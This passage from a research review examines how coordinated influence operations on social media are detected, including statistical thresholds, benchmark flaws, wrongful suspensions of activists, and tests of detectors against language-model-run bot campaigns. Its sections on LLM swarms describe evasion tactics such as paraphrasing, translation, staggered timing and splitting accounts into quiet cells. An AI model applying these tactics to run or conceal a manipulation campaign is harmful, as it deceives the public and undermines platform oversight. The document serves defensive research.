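Here, $n_k$ is the size of group $k$ and $p_k$ is the share of its accounts that belong to the operation. The researchers set $p_k$ to zero for ungrouped accounts, intending to penalise methods that split an operation up. But this removes those accounts from both the numerator and the denominator, so a method that found one correct pair and left every other member of the operation ungrouped would still get a perfect score of 1.

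In the operation from the United Arab Emirates, the best group found by the combined method contained only members of the operation, but only 3% of them. Comparing text found 78% of the members, but only 58% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the operation. An investigator might prefer the combined method for a reliable first lead, but would learn more about the whole operation by comparing text.

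F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were low. In their later paper, *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues report that the best median F1 score among the 20 methods was 0.39, for synchronised hashtags. A detector with 39% precision and 39% recall would get that score. Their new method scored 0.62 using reposts, but they gave it the number of operation members to look for, which a real investigator would not know.

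Even 0.39 partly overstates how well the methods would work without labels. For methods that sort accounts into groups, the researchers used the labels to pick the group that best matched the operation, which an analyst would otherwise have to find among many others. The scoring can also understate what these methods find, because one that splits an operation across five groups gets credit only for the best match. This doesn't affect methods that only flag accounts, since the researchers scored all their flagged accounts together.

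Many of the failures come from the kind of behaviour a method compares. One Venezuelan operation's 578 accounts published almost 985,000 posts, of which only 1,416 were reposts. The four earlier methods that relied on reposts found essentially none of these accounts. BLOC, which compares the overall pattern of actions, found 76% of them with a precision of 71%.

### Why older papers report higher scores

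Older papers often report much higher scores than 0.39, partly because they set an easier task. A classifier trained on some members of an operation and tested on others can learn that operation's habits. The methods in the comparison were not trained on members of the operations they were tested on.

The organic accounts in older studies were also easier to tell apart from operations. Seckin and colleagues describe one earlier study that compared operations with members of the US Congress and the British Parliament, academics and security researchers, and another that included randomly chosen accounts. A detector can separate such accounts from an operation by their subject matter, without detecting any coordination. It is harder to pick out an operation among people who use the same hashtags on the same day.

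Many studies also covered only a few operations. A method based on reposts can do very well if its designers test it on operations that repost heavily, but the accounts in several of the 26 datasets hardly repost at all.

The proportion of organic accounts in a dataset also has a large effect on the F1 score. Suppose a detector finds 80% of an operation's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of organic ones. The dataset for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates has 240 operation accounts and 370 organic ones, so the detector would get an F1 score of 0.88. The Qatari dataset has 29 operation accounts and 19,481 organic ones, so the same detector would find about 23 operation accounts and wrongly flag about 195 organic ones, for an F1 score of 0.19. On a live platform, the operation's share of accounts would usually be even smaller.

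## When can a coordinating group not be found, or be mistaken for a crowd?

Most of the detectors described so far will find groups in almost any data, even among strangers. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues first ask whether accounts acting independently could have produced the same pattern. If not, they ask whether the difference is large enough for any method to find the group. The answers depend heavily on what counts as independent behaviour.

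### Why independent people act together

People who live in the same country tend to be awake at the same hours, so their posts bunch together. A viral post reaches thousands of people within minutes, and many repost it immediately. Heavy users share so much that their shares overlap with almost everyone else's.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured how heavy hashtag use affects the similarity between accounts. They in effect reassigned the hashtags in the dataset for a Cuban operation at random, keeping each account's number of uses and each hashtag's popularity. The median cosine similarity was then about 0.2 for two accounts with ten uses each and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each.

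In the real data, the researchers picked out two pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity, about 0.74. In the random version of the data, similarity was at least that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one. A detector with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would flag both pairs, though only the quieter pair's similarity is surprising.

Silva and colleagues then ranked accounts by how surprising their overlaps in reposts, hashtags and links were. On nine of the labelled datasets, their best variant had a mean AUC of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. It was nearly perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's. It could not score about half of the operations' accounts because they had too few qualifying posts. The method ignores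 when accounts act and their interests, so two keen followers of the same football club could still look suspicious.

### Four definitions of chance

Iannucci and colleagues take the shared items as given and test only the timing. For each item that two accounts both used, they measure the average gap between one account's action and the other's next action. They then generate 100 versions with randomly redrawn times. If $r$ of these versions have a gap at least as short as the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/101$, so four such versions would give about 0.05. Fisher's method combines the p-values for all the items that the pair shared in one modality.

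The researchers tried four null models, which redraw the times in different ways.

| Null model | Where the random times come from | Coincidences that still look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Any time between the first and last action of that kind in the dataset | Being active in the same months, daily rhythms, viral posts |
| Uniform-account | Any time between the account's own first and last action | Daily rhythms, viral posts |
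| Account-activity | The same date, at an hour typical of that account on that weekday | Viral posts |
| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts used the item | Similar personal routines |

If two strangers both post only during their lunch breaks, their repeated matches look like coordination under the uniform-account model but not under the account-activity model. If they both repost breaking news a minute after it appears, that looks suspicious under the account-activity model but not under the item-virality model.

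The item-virality model has the serious side effect of counting rare shared items against coordination, though other detectors treat them as the best evidence for it. Many posts and links in the datasets have exactly two users. If each used the item once, redrawing from those two times can never produce a longer gap than the real one, so the p-value is always 1. An operation that creates most of a burst also supplies most of the times the model compares it with, so the model treats the burst as normal.

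None of the four models allows for both personal routines and viral posts. Iannucci and colleagues suggest building one that does, but warn that it might also class real coordination as ordinary behavior.

### From pairs of accounts to a raised block

In a large dataset, one pair of accounts that behave suspiciously alike is weak evidence of coordination. Among 10,000 accounts there are 49,995,000 pairs, so a similarity that arises by chance in one pair in a thousand will appear in about 50,000 pairs. But if a hundred accounts are all slightly more similar to one another than expected, chance is a much less plausible explanation.

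To combine the evidence, the researchers give each pair of accounts $i$ and $j$ a score based on its p-value:

$$Y_{ij}=-\ln p_{ij}-1$$

For independent accounts, $-\ln p$ averages 1, so the score averages 0. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 2.0, and a p-value of 0.5 gives −0.3. The signal strength, $\mu$, is the mean score of the pairs inside the coordinating group.

The scores for every pair can be arranged in a grid with a row and a column for each of the $n$ accounts. If the $k$ coordinating accounts were next to one another, their scores would form a square block slightly above the noise. An investigator sees the rows and columns in no useful order and has to work out whether there is a block. Statisticians call this the planted submatrix problem and had already worked out when it is solvable. Iannucci and colleagues adapted those results to coordination.

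### The thresholds for 100 accounts among 10,000

Detection is "impossible" below the first of these two values of $\mu$ and "easy" above the second:

$$\mu_1=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt2\,n}{k^2}\right\},\qquad \mu_2=\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt n}{k-1},\ \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right\}$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, the first threshold is the smaller of 0.31 and 1.41, and the second is the smaller of 1.01 and 1.43. Detection is therefore impossible below 0.31, "hard" between 0.31 and 1.01, and easy above 1.01.

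The figures 1.43 and 1.01 come from two tests that a computer can run quickly. The sum test adds up all the scores in the grid. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so it raises the total by $4{,}950\mu$ on average, while chance moves the total by about 7,071 either way. These amounts are equal when $\mu$ is 1.43.

The spectral test uses the largest eigenvalue of the grid, which measures the grid's strongest overall pattern. The block stands out from the noise once its contribution to this pattern, $99\mu$, exceeds $\sqrt n=100$, which happens when $\mu$ is above about 1.01.

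A slower test could check every possible group of 100 accounts and pick the one with the highest total. There are about $10^{242}$ such groups, and the highest total among them would be roughly 2,135 by chance. A real group's expected total reaches that level when $\mu$ is 0.43. No computer could finish the search, so the data can contain enough information to identify the group even when finding it this way is impractical. Nobody has shown whether any test, however slow, works when $\mu$ is between 0.31 and 0.43.

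"Impossible" here means that below 0.31, every test's probability of a false alarm plus its probability of a miss is at least 0.34. That limit would still allow a test that is wrong 17% of the time in each direction, which many people would find useful. But for groups this small, requiring a different error level barely changes the threshold, so "impossible" is nearly accurate.

"Hard" means only that the sum test and the spectral test both fail. The mathematics does not rule out a better fast test at this group size.

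Even in a group that is easy to detect, a typical pair of accounts would not look statistically significant by itself. The geometric mean of the p-values inside the group is 0.13 at the upper threshold of 1.01 and 0.27 at 0.31, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts.

Small groups are much harder to find, as these thresholds for 10,000 accounts show.

| Accounts in the group | Impossible below | Easy above |
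|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An operator could exploit this by splitting 100 accounts into five cells of 20 that never act alike. The spectral test would then need a signal five times as strong to detect a cell. However, the cells could no longer all post the same hashtag at the same moment, and that kind of burst helps a hashtag trend.

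A coordinating group is also harder to detect in a bigger crowd. For 100 accounts among a million, the thresholds rise to 0.43 and 10.1, which is a good reason to search within one topic rather than across a whole platform.

Detecting a group is also easier than identifying its members. For a group of 200, the sum test works from a signal of 0.36, but it produces a single total that doesn't identify any accounts. The spectral test can point to particular accounts, but it needs a signal of 0.50.

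### What several modalities add

If a group coordinates in several ways, or modalities, at once, an investigator can add the scores. With $M$ modalities, the signal grows by a factor of $M$ but independent noise grows only by $\sqrt M$, so every threshold falls by a factor of $\sqrt M$. Four equally informative modalities would halve the thresholds in the example to about 0.15 and 0.51. A group with a signal of 0.6 in each modality would then be easy to find from the combined scores, even though it would be hard to find from any one of them.

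Pooling modalities helps less than this in real operations. The 26 labelled datasets cover seven modalities, but in the median operation the average pair of accounts shared items in only 1.34 modalities. Different members also tended to use different modalities, so adding a weak modality often diluted the signal from a strong one. Every operation that was easy to detect with pooling was already easy to detect in at least one modality alone.

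Pooling even made it harder to identify the group's members. One of the paper's search methods, which starts with a promising group and swaps accounts in and out, had a median F1 score of 0.37 to 0.69, depending on the null model, on the single modalities where detection was easy. On the pooled data, it scored 0.02 to 0.19.

### What the mathematics assumes

The thresholds hold for an idealised operation with one group of known size, in which every pair of members is equally synchronised. A real operation may have several teams with different jobs, or a few tightly controlled accounts surrounded by looser ones.

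The mathematics also treats the scores of different pairs as independent, which isn't quite true because an account that reacts to everything within seconds will have high scores with many other accounts at once. The null model must be correct too, so that ordinary pairs average 0.

Finally, the formulas assume that every pair shares at least one item. Most pairs in real data share none, and the researchers scored them 0. This removes noise from the grid, so the true thresholds may be lower than the calculated ones, and some groups in the "impossible" range could be detectable.

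### How the labelled operations compare with the thresholds

Iannucci and colleagues placed real operations on this scale by averaging the scores of the accounts that Twitter had attributed to each operation. They did this for 199 "layers", most of which cover one modality in one operation. The table shows how many layers were easy under each null model, and how well the spectral method then identified the members.

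| Null model | Mean signal | Easy | Hard or impossible | No signal | Median F1 on easy layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 3.43 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Uniform-account | 2.57 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Account-activity | 0.73 | 54% | 38% | 9% | 0.46 |
| Item-virality | 0.37 | 36% | 14% | 50% | 0.39 |

Depending on which null model defines chance, the same records can make most operations look easy to detect or leave half of the layers with no measurable signal. Only 22% of the single-modality layers fell in the same category under all four null models. A claim that an operation "could have been detected" therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as chance.

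The spectral method's median F1 score was at most 0.04 on layers that were hard or impossible, so the thresholds seem to separate hopeless cases from promising ones. Some of this agreement is built in, though, because the researchers used the same labels to calculate the signal and to grade the method, and a method that looks for high scores will miss an operation whose accounts don't have them.

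The agreement is also far from perfect. Under the account-activity model, the spectral method beat chance on 18 of the 51 layers where detection was supposed to be impossible. On easy layers, it failed to beat chance in 17% to 46% of cases, depending on the null model.

Even on the easy layers, the method typically found only 34% to 38% of an operation's accounts, even though it was given the number to look for. An investigator facing an unknown operation knows neither its size nor its signal strength, and so can't place it on the scale in advance. The thresholds are more useful for working out what a search could have missed. If an analyst examines 10,000 accounts with a fast test and finds nothing, a weakly synchronised group of 50 could still be there.

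### Dense groups are almost everywhere

The results give good reason to doubt that an unusually dense cluster is evidence of an operation, although analysts often treat it that way, especially if it passes a significance test.

One of the search methods looked for the densest group in each layer without being told its size. The researchers then shuffled the scores among the pairs and checked whether the same search found anything as dense. Depending on the null model, the group found in the original data was significantly denser in 91% to 96% of the layers, but only 42% to 72% of them had a group with more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would contain. Across the four null models, 81 layers fell in the impossible range. The search found a significantly dense group in 77 of them, and its median F1 score there was zero.

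The significance test is probably too easy to pass, because shuffling breaks up every pattern in the grid, including the many high scores of a single fast-reacting account and the overlaps among people who share interests. Almost any real community will look dense compared with the shuffled grid.

The misleading groups can look more coordinated than the operation does. When the researchers pooled all the modalities, the accounts that the spectral method selected had a signal 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as that of the labelled accounts, but only 4% to 22% of the selected accounts were labelled. Some of the rest may belong to spam networks or other operations that Twitter never identified, and others may be people who follow the same news closely, but the scores don't distinguish between them.

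### Why the crudest null models did best

Across all single-modality layers, the spectral method had higher median F1 scores with the two uniform models (0.36 and 0.40) than with the account-activity model (0.24) or the item-virality model (0.18). This should worry anyone who tests detectors on these datasets, because the uniform models should have given the worst results. They ignore daily rhythms and viral posts, so they make ordinary accounts look suspicious.

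Iannucci and colleagues suspect the data make the task too easy, perhaps because Twitter mainly caught operations that made little effort to imitate people's timing.

The comparison accounts could also be responsible. As Seckin and colleagues acknowledge, these accounts' records often cover only a short period, while an operation account's can span years. The same behaviour looks far more suspicious when the records are longer. Suppose two accounts share a link an hour apart. If both were active only on that day, random times would fall within an hour of each other about 8% of the time, and the pair would score about 1.4 under the uniform-account model. If both were active for three years, random times would almost never fall so close together, and the pair would score 3.6, the highest possible for a single item.

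If either explanation is right, detectors do better on these datasets than they would against a careful operator on a live platform. Iannucci and colleagues call for new datasets with more varied operations and more realistic comparison accounts.

### Activists, politicians and fans

Panayiotou and colleagues note that grassroots mobilisation and orchestrated manipulation can leave the same patterns. Even a perfect test for coordination would therefore flag people who have done nothing wrong. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reports that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

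Bot scores don't reliably show whether accounts are coordinating either. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out that they can flag openly declared bots as suspicious and miss human trolls who write every post themselves.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) described a case of misclassification in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They trained a classifier to recognise disinformation campaigns from features of their coordination networks, such as how many accounts posted the same link within a minute of one another. They compared these campaigns with four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament, academics and a random set of users.

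The classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 on new activity by campaigns it had trained on. On campaigns and communities it had not seen before, the score fell to 0.71, mainly because of false alarms. That score came from a test with one campaign for every three legitimate communities. With one for every nine, only 28% of the classifier's alarms were correct. Real platforms have far more legitimate communities than campaigns, so the share of correct alarms would presumably be even lower there.

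Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a legitimate group for a campaign. Three coincided with public events that gave hundreds of politicians a reason to post about the same subject at once. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address in February 2019 and, later that month, to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and members of the British Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little activity and no obvious explanation. The study included only four legitimate groups, too few to show how often other communities would trigger a false alarm, but the researchers concluded that the method was not ready for use at scale.

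Facebook made a similar mistake in 2020, when it locked the personal accounts of more than 200 people who ran pages for environmental and Indigenous organisations, a few days before a joint online protest against a backer of the Coastal GasLink pipeline in Canada. Facebook reinstated them after about three days and told National Observer that its systems had removed the accounts by mistake. The Hill's *Facebook suspends environmental groups, enraging activists* reports that the activists remained suspicious. Coordination detectors look for groups of linked accounts preparing to act together, but Facebook never explained what had triggered the suspensions.

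In an even less clear case, Facebook deactivated up to 60 accounts in Tunisia in late May 2020 and blamed a technical error. It then announced, in its report on coordinated inauthentic behaviour for the same month, that it had deliberately removed a much larger number of Tunisian accounts, according to *Tunisia*, an article in the ecoi.net database. Given the timing, the smaller group might have been caught up in the larger removal, but that is only a guess.

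Fans face the same risk because they post often and about the same things. MEL Magazine interviewed a fan of the Korean band BTS who had posted about the group 20 or 30 times a day, mostly sharing links to polls and fan accounts. She was sure Twitter had mistaken her for a bot and suspended her for it, though Twitter never confirmed this.

Errors like these still happen. In March 2026, X users complained of suspensions for "inauthentic behaviors". X's head of product said that a faulty spam filter had wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours and that X had reinstated 99% of them (PiunikaWeb, 2026). He gave no total, so nobody outside X knows how many accounts make up the remaining 1%.

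On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that the company's explanation changed overnight. Meta first cited unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. It then cited a tool using Anthropic's Claude that had read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. Meta apologised and said the requests had "resembled automated bot traffic" (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*).

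This was one account, and Meta's explanation concerns automation rather than coordination. But the mistake did more harm than usual because the account was offline for 90 minutes during a protest, and restoring it afterwards couldn't undo that. Meta is also handing more of its reviews to language models, which by June 2026 had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Wallace. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers, but that figure does not measure how often Meta's systems mistake a genuine movement for a fake one.

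## Do these methods still catch accounts run by language models?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on operations from before ChatGPT, when accounts in a group often posted the same text at the same moment. Groups that use language models can escape detectors that look for copied text or simultaneous posts. Detectors that compare the meaning of posts still find these groups easily if the accounts push one message often, but not if each account does so only occasionally. The evidence comes from staged campaigns, since nobody has publicly documented a full swarm to test on.

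### Wording, timing and the thing promoted

A coordinated group can leave traces in how its accounts word their posts, when they act and what they promote.

Wording is now the cheapest signal to vary, because a language model can paraphrase or translate a message a thousand times for very little money. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues that astroturfing is recognisable partly because hired workers don't care about the cause and put little effort into making their accounts distinct. That reason no longer holds if a model does the writing, but any information campaign still has to coordinate its messages, which is the paper's other reason.

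A simple script can also vary the timing of posts. But topics move up trend lists by growing suddenly, so a group that spreads its posts over a day loses much of their effect.

Coordinated accounts have the hardest time hiding what they promote, because they have to post a hashtag to make it trend and share a post to boost it. In the simulated political campaign, a model wrote every post afresh, but the campaign agents' reposts still overlapped about three times as much as those of organic agents. A group that wants to spread a claim has more freedom, because its accounts don't need to use the same hashtag, link or even phrase. A detector then has to compare what the posts mean.

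### Detectors that judge one account at a time

The fox8 botnet was an early sign, in 2023, that detection tools can miss accounts run by language models. According to the Observatory on Social Media, Botometer, a tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated the bots as human-like. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out. A coordination detector could have found the bots, but the researchers found them through posts that inadvertently revealed a language model had written them.

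Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, combined 1,907 real Reddit accounts with 1,000 simulated ones run by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that generated their posts and determined whom they answered. They trained each of 11 detection methods separately on each dataset, so their results show only how hard the new bots were to detect for methods trained on them. The study did not test whether detectors trained on older data fail on new bots, though other researchers sometimes cite it as proof that they do.

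Methods that relied on text did very poorly at detecting the bots. One that used only text was right 51% of the time. Another, which combined text with profile details, was right 68% of the time, compared with 73% to 96% on five older datasets. The best method, which also used the network of replies, was right 90% of the time, better than on three of the four older datasets where it could be run.

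That success may be an artefact of how the data was collected. Qiao and colleagues had collected the real users' posts beforehand, so no real user replied to a bot, and methods that used the network could exploit the missing replies. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), such methods had F1 scores of 60–70% on bots designed to form a realistic social network, compared with 85–95% on traditional datasets.

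Later detectors have improved on BotSim's figures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, report 97.5% accuracy on the same data. Their detector was more accurate with profile details alone (99.0%) and less accurate with only posts (79.5%) or only the sequence of actions (55.0%). It may therefore have learned how the simulation fills in a profile, which would not help against a different botnet.

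The detector also scored 98.5% on the fox8 data using profile details alone, matching the full version. But the human accounts in that data came from datasets compiled years before the bots appeared, and the profile details included each account's creation date, so the detector could partly be separating old accounts from new ones.

### Campaigns hidden in real Telegram data

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested whether detectors can find coordinated groups rather than single bots. It used 1.07 million messages posted from March to August 2025 in 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. About a fifth of the messages concern Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran.

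The researchers then used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Chinese model, to write fictional campaigns and inserted them into their copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. A campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, each imitating the style of a real one. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most campaigns, four that pushed the campaign's story. They varied wording, timing and use of links in 20 combinations, and generated each one three times.

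They tried five detectors. Three looked for identical text, shared links or activity in the same two-minute intervals. A fourth looked for posts with mostly the same words. The last compared meaning using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from each post, with similar lists for an English sentence and its Russian translation. Two posts matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other.

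The table gives the AUC for seven of the campaigns. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, the researchers ranked channels by meaning, took as many of the highest-ranked channels as the campaign had, and checked how many of them belonged to the campaign.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Same timing | Similar words | Similar meaning | Correct at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
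| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Half in Russian, spread over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased and spread out, only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 100% |
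| Paraphrased and spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Each channel's own voice, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Comparing posts by meaning revealed all the coordination that paraphrase and translation had hidden, as long as each channel pushed the story four times a day. The AUC rounded to 1.00 in all 18 such campaigns.

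The timing detector also did well whenever channels posted within five minutes of one another, no matter how differently they worded their posts. So a burst like those in Turkey would still stand out even if a language model wrote every post.

### Why quiet campaigns escape

The detector based on meaning failed when each channel pushed the story only once a day. The scoring rule shows why. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$, the detector counts the matching posts, $c_{ij}$, and adjusts for how much the two channels publish:

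$$w_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

Here, $n_i$ is the number of original posts by channel $i$. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values of $w$.

Suppose each campaign post matches one post from every other channel in the campaign, and the cover posts match nothing. With four campaign posts out of 14 a day, $w$ is 4/14, or 0.29, and the score is 1.43. With one out of 11, $w$ is 0.09 and the score is 0.45. In a week without a campaign, the median real channel scored 0.14, but a tenth of real channels scored above 0.44, because news channels often report the same events in similar terms. A channel with only one campaign post a day would therefore score about as high as the most repetitive tenth of ordinary channels.

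A method can have an AUC of 0.94 and still produce a nearly useless list of suspects. An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of the ordinary channels rank above a given member of the campaign. With up to 195 ordinary channels, that is up to about 12 channels, enough to fill the top ten.

An analyst could lower the threshold, but the detector would then flag many innocent channels. When the threshold was low enough to catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The detector based on similar words had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran.

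The test may understate how easily an analyst could find a large quiet group. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested a quiet group of only ten channels, each posting once a day, and their score counts only a channel's five strongest links, so a hundred channels would score no higher than ten. The detection thresholds imply that a method combining weak evidence from every pair of channels should do better as the group grows. Ten posts a day are far too few to make a topic trend, so a small quiet campaign is better suited to slow persuasion.

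Detection was also easier in this test because the campaigns did not adapt after being detected and most devoted more than a quarter of their posts to one story. None of the five detectors compared hashtags or looked for channels that forwarded the same posts, so the study did not test detection using the traces that matter most for trends.

### The same detectors inside a simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated the Telegram network, using Qwen to run 100 channels based on real ones. They replayed real messages from 20 official and state-media channels to bring in the news. The simulation followed daily attention to the conflict fairly well, and its correlation with the real figures was 0.86. But on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, simulated posts about the conflict rose to 2.2 times their previous level, compared with 10.6 times in reality.

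Every detector failed in the simulation. The detector based on meaning had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. At the threshold that caught 80% of a campaign's channels, it also flagged more than half of the 120 innocent ones. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, so they looked coordinated even without a campaign. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times that of the real channels.

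The researchers consider this the main cause, but the campaigns were also better hidden because their channels published an average of 45.5 cover posts a day instead of ten. This lowers the expected score from 1.43 to about 0.40. The channels would have been hard to find among the real ones too.

This is a problem for Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors on simulated swarms, which they make because defenders can't observe how a real swarm makes decisions. A simulation can supply campaigns with known members, but if its ordinary users all sound alike, it will make detectors look worse than they are. Ordinary users on real networks could also start to sound alike if more people write their posts with language models.

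Comparing the meaning of posts cannot separate a campaign's members from the people it has convinced. Some innocent channels in the simulation had picked up a campaign's story and repeated it in their own words. In the runs with paraphrased campaigns, 11 of about 65 wrongly flagged channels had done this.

### Looking for AI-written posts

Another approach is to find posts that a model probably wrote, then look for patterns among them. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and compared several detectors of AI-written text. The best detector used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often train to classify text. Grimme then grouped the results by time, user and topic, because one flagged post is little evidence of a campaign.

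This method recovered clear patterns of small campaigns in artificial scenarios. Grimme then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found a growing amount of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

The election data have no known answers, unlike the artificial scenarios, so the second result depends on how often the text detector is wrong. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* estimates that about 1.4% of texts about that election on X were AI-generated. When AI-written posts are this rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

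*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), which also covers the 2024 election, used a text detector with a precision of 87% to 97% in validation. If half of the validation posts were AI-written, its precision would fall to between 9% and 31% on a platform where 1.4% of posts are. The 1.4% figure is also a detector's estimate, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human posts would report 1% AI content even if there were none.

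Grouping reduces this problem if errors are independent. With a 1% error rate, the detector would wrongly flag three or more of 20 posts for only about one person in a thousand. But errors probably cluster. The detector will repeatedly flag someone whose style resembles a model's, or a group of people who share the same press release, and grouping would then make these errors look like a campaign.

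Even when a post really is AI-written, that doesn't prove it belongs to a campaign, because many people use chatbots to polish what they write. A rising share of AI-written posts could simply reflect wider use of chatbots.

Text detectors can also miss AI-written posts. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), a RoBERTa detector was up to 99% accurate on text from standard models but significantly less accurate in harder conditions. The study also found that models trained further on people's posts wrote more like people. In 2026, Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI found that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors, according to the title of an analysis cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

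Qwen's simulated Telegram posts were easy to recognise by comparison. A classifier separated them from real posts with an AUC of 0.96, but it was trained on examples of Qwen's writing, which an investigator may not have.

### Will swarms escape detection?

In the Telegram results, detectors of copied text and simultaneous posts did no better than guessing once a campaign reworded its posts and spaced them out, as Schroeder and colleagues expected of swarms. But comparing the meaning of posts still exposed every campaign that repeated its story often, so the results do not support the broader idea that swarms will be invisible.

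*Lost in Transformation*, by Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, reports that simple similarity measures can no longer detect campaigns written by language models. This is consistent with the poor results from matching identical text, but sentence embeddings, a more capable measure, did work.

Operators would probably respond to better detectors, as the agents in the simulated ban experiment did. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. They therefore say the aim of detection is to make manipulation more expensive and riskier, not to prevent it completely.

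Detectors can already make trends harder to manipulate, because a group has to choose between exposing its coordinated timing and losing momentum on the trending list. Real operators also have not always tried to hide their coordination, and some who used Claude still published nearly identical posts.

### What outsiders cannot see

Platforms have evidence that does not depend on what an account writes. *Social diffusion sources can escape detection* notes that platforms such as Facebook log all activity, so someone who starts a rumour may hide from outside observers but not from the platform's administrators. Platforms can typically also check which devices and network addresses accounts share, and rewording posts does not hide those links.

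Outsiders depend on the data platforms release, and platforms now release less. X, for example, stopped publishing which app an account used to post. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues blame platforms' strict data-sharing rules for the lack of datasets for comparing detectors. They propose assembling artificial campaigns from parts of real ones.

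Most researchers discover AI-run networks by running into a bot or receiving a tip, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes at least 686 accounts that published more than 130,000 posts to influence the 2024 US election, and says researchers had identified relatively few large campaigns of this kind.

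Owners of popular accounts still have some useful data of their own. In *Manufactured debate*, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments that people and bots left over a year on the Facebook and Instagram accounts of nine European public news outlets. They found more coordinated inauthentic activity about Iran than about any other topic. But an outlet can see only the comments on its own pages, not what the same commenters do elsewhere.

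Platforms have the fullest records but mixed incentives to act on them, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue, as Schroeder and colleagues point out. They want platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy, and to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X published 24 hours of live updates on its fight against AI chatbot spam in July 2026. The updates gave X's own view of the problem, and outsiders would need the underlying records to check how many bots X missed or how many people it wrongly flagged.

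## Does manufactured popularity change minds, and what weakens it?

A group of accounts can evade every detector and still have little effect. Its topic has to reach a trend list, people have to see it, some of them have to take it up, and doing so has to change what they believe or do. A campaign can fail at any of these steps. There is strong evidence that campaigns can get topics onto trend lists, but only weak evidence that they change minds.

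### Reaching the list and being seen

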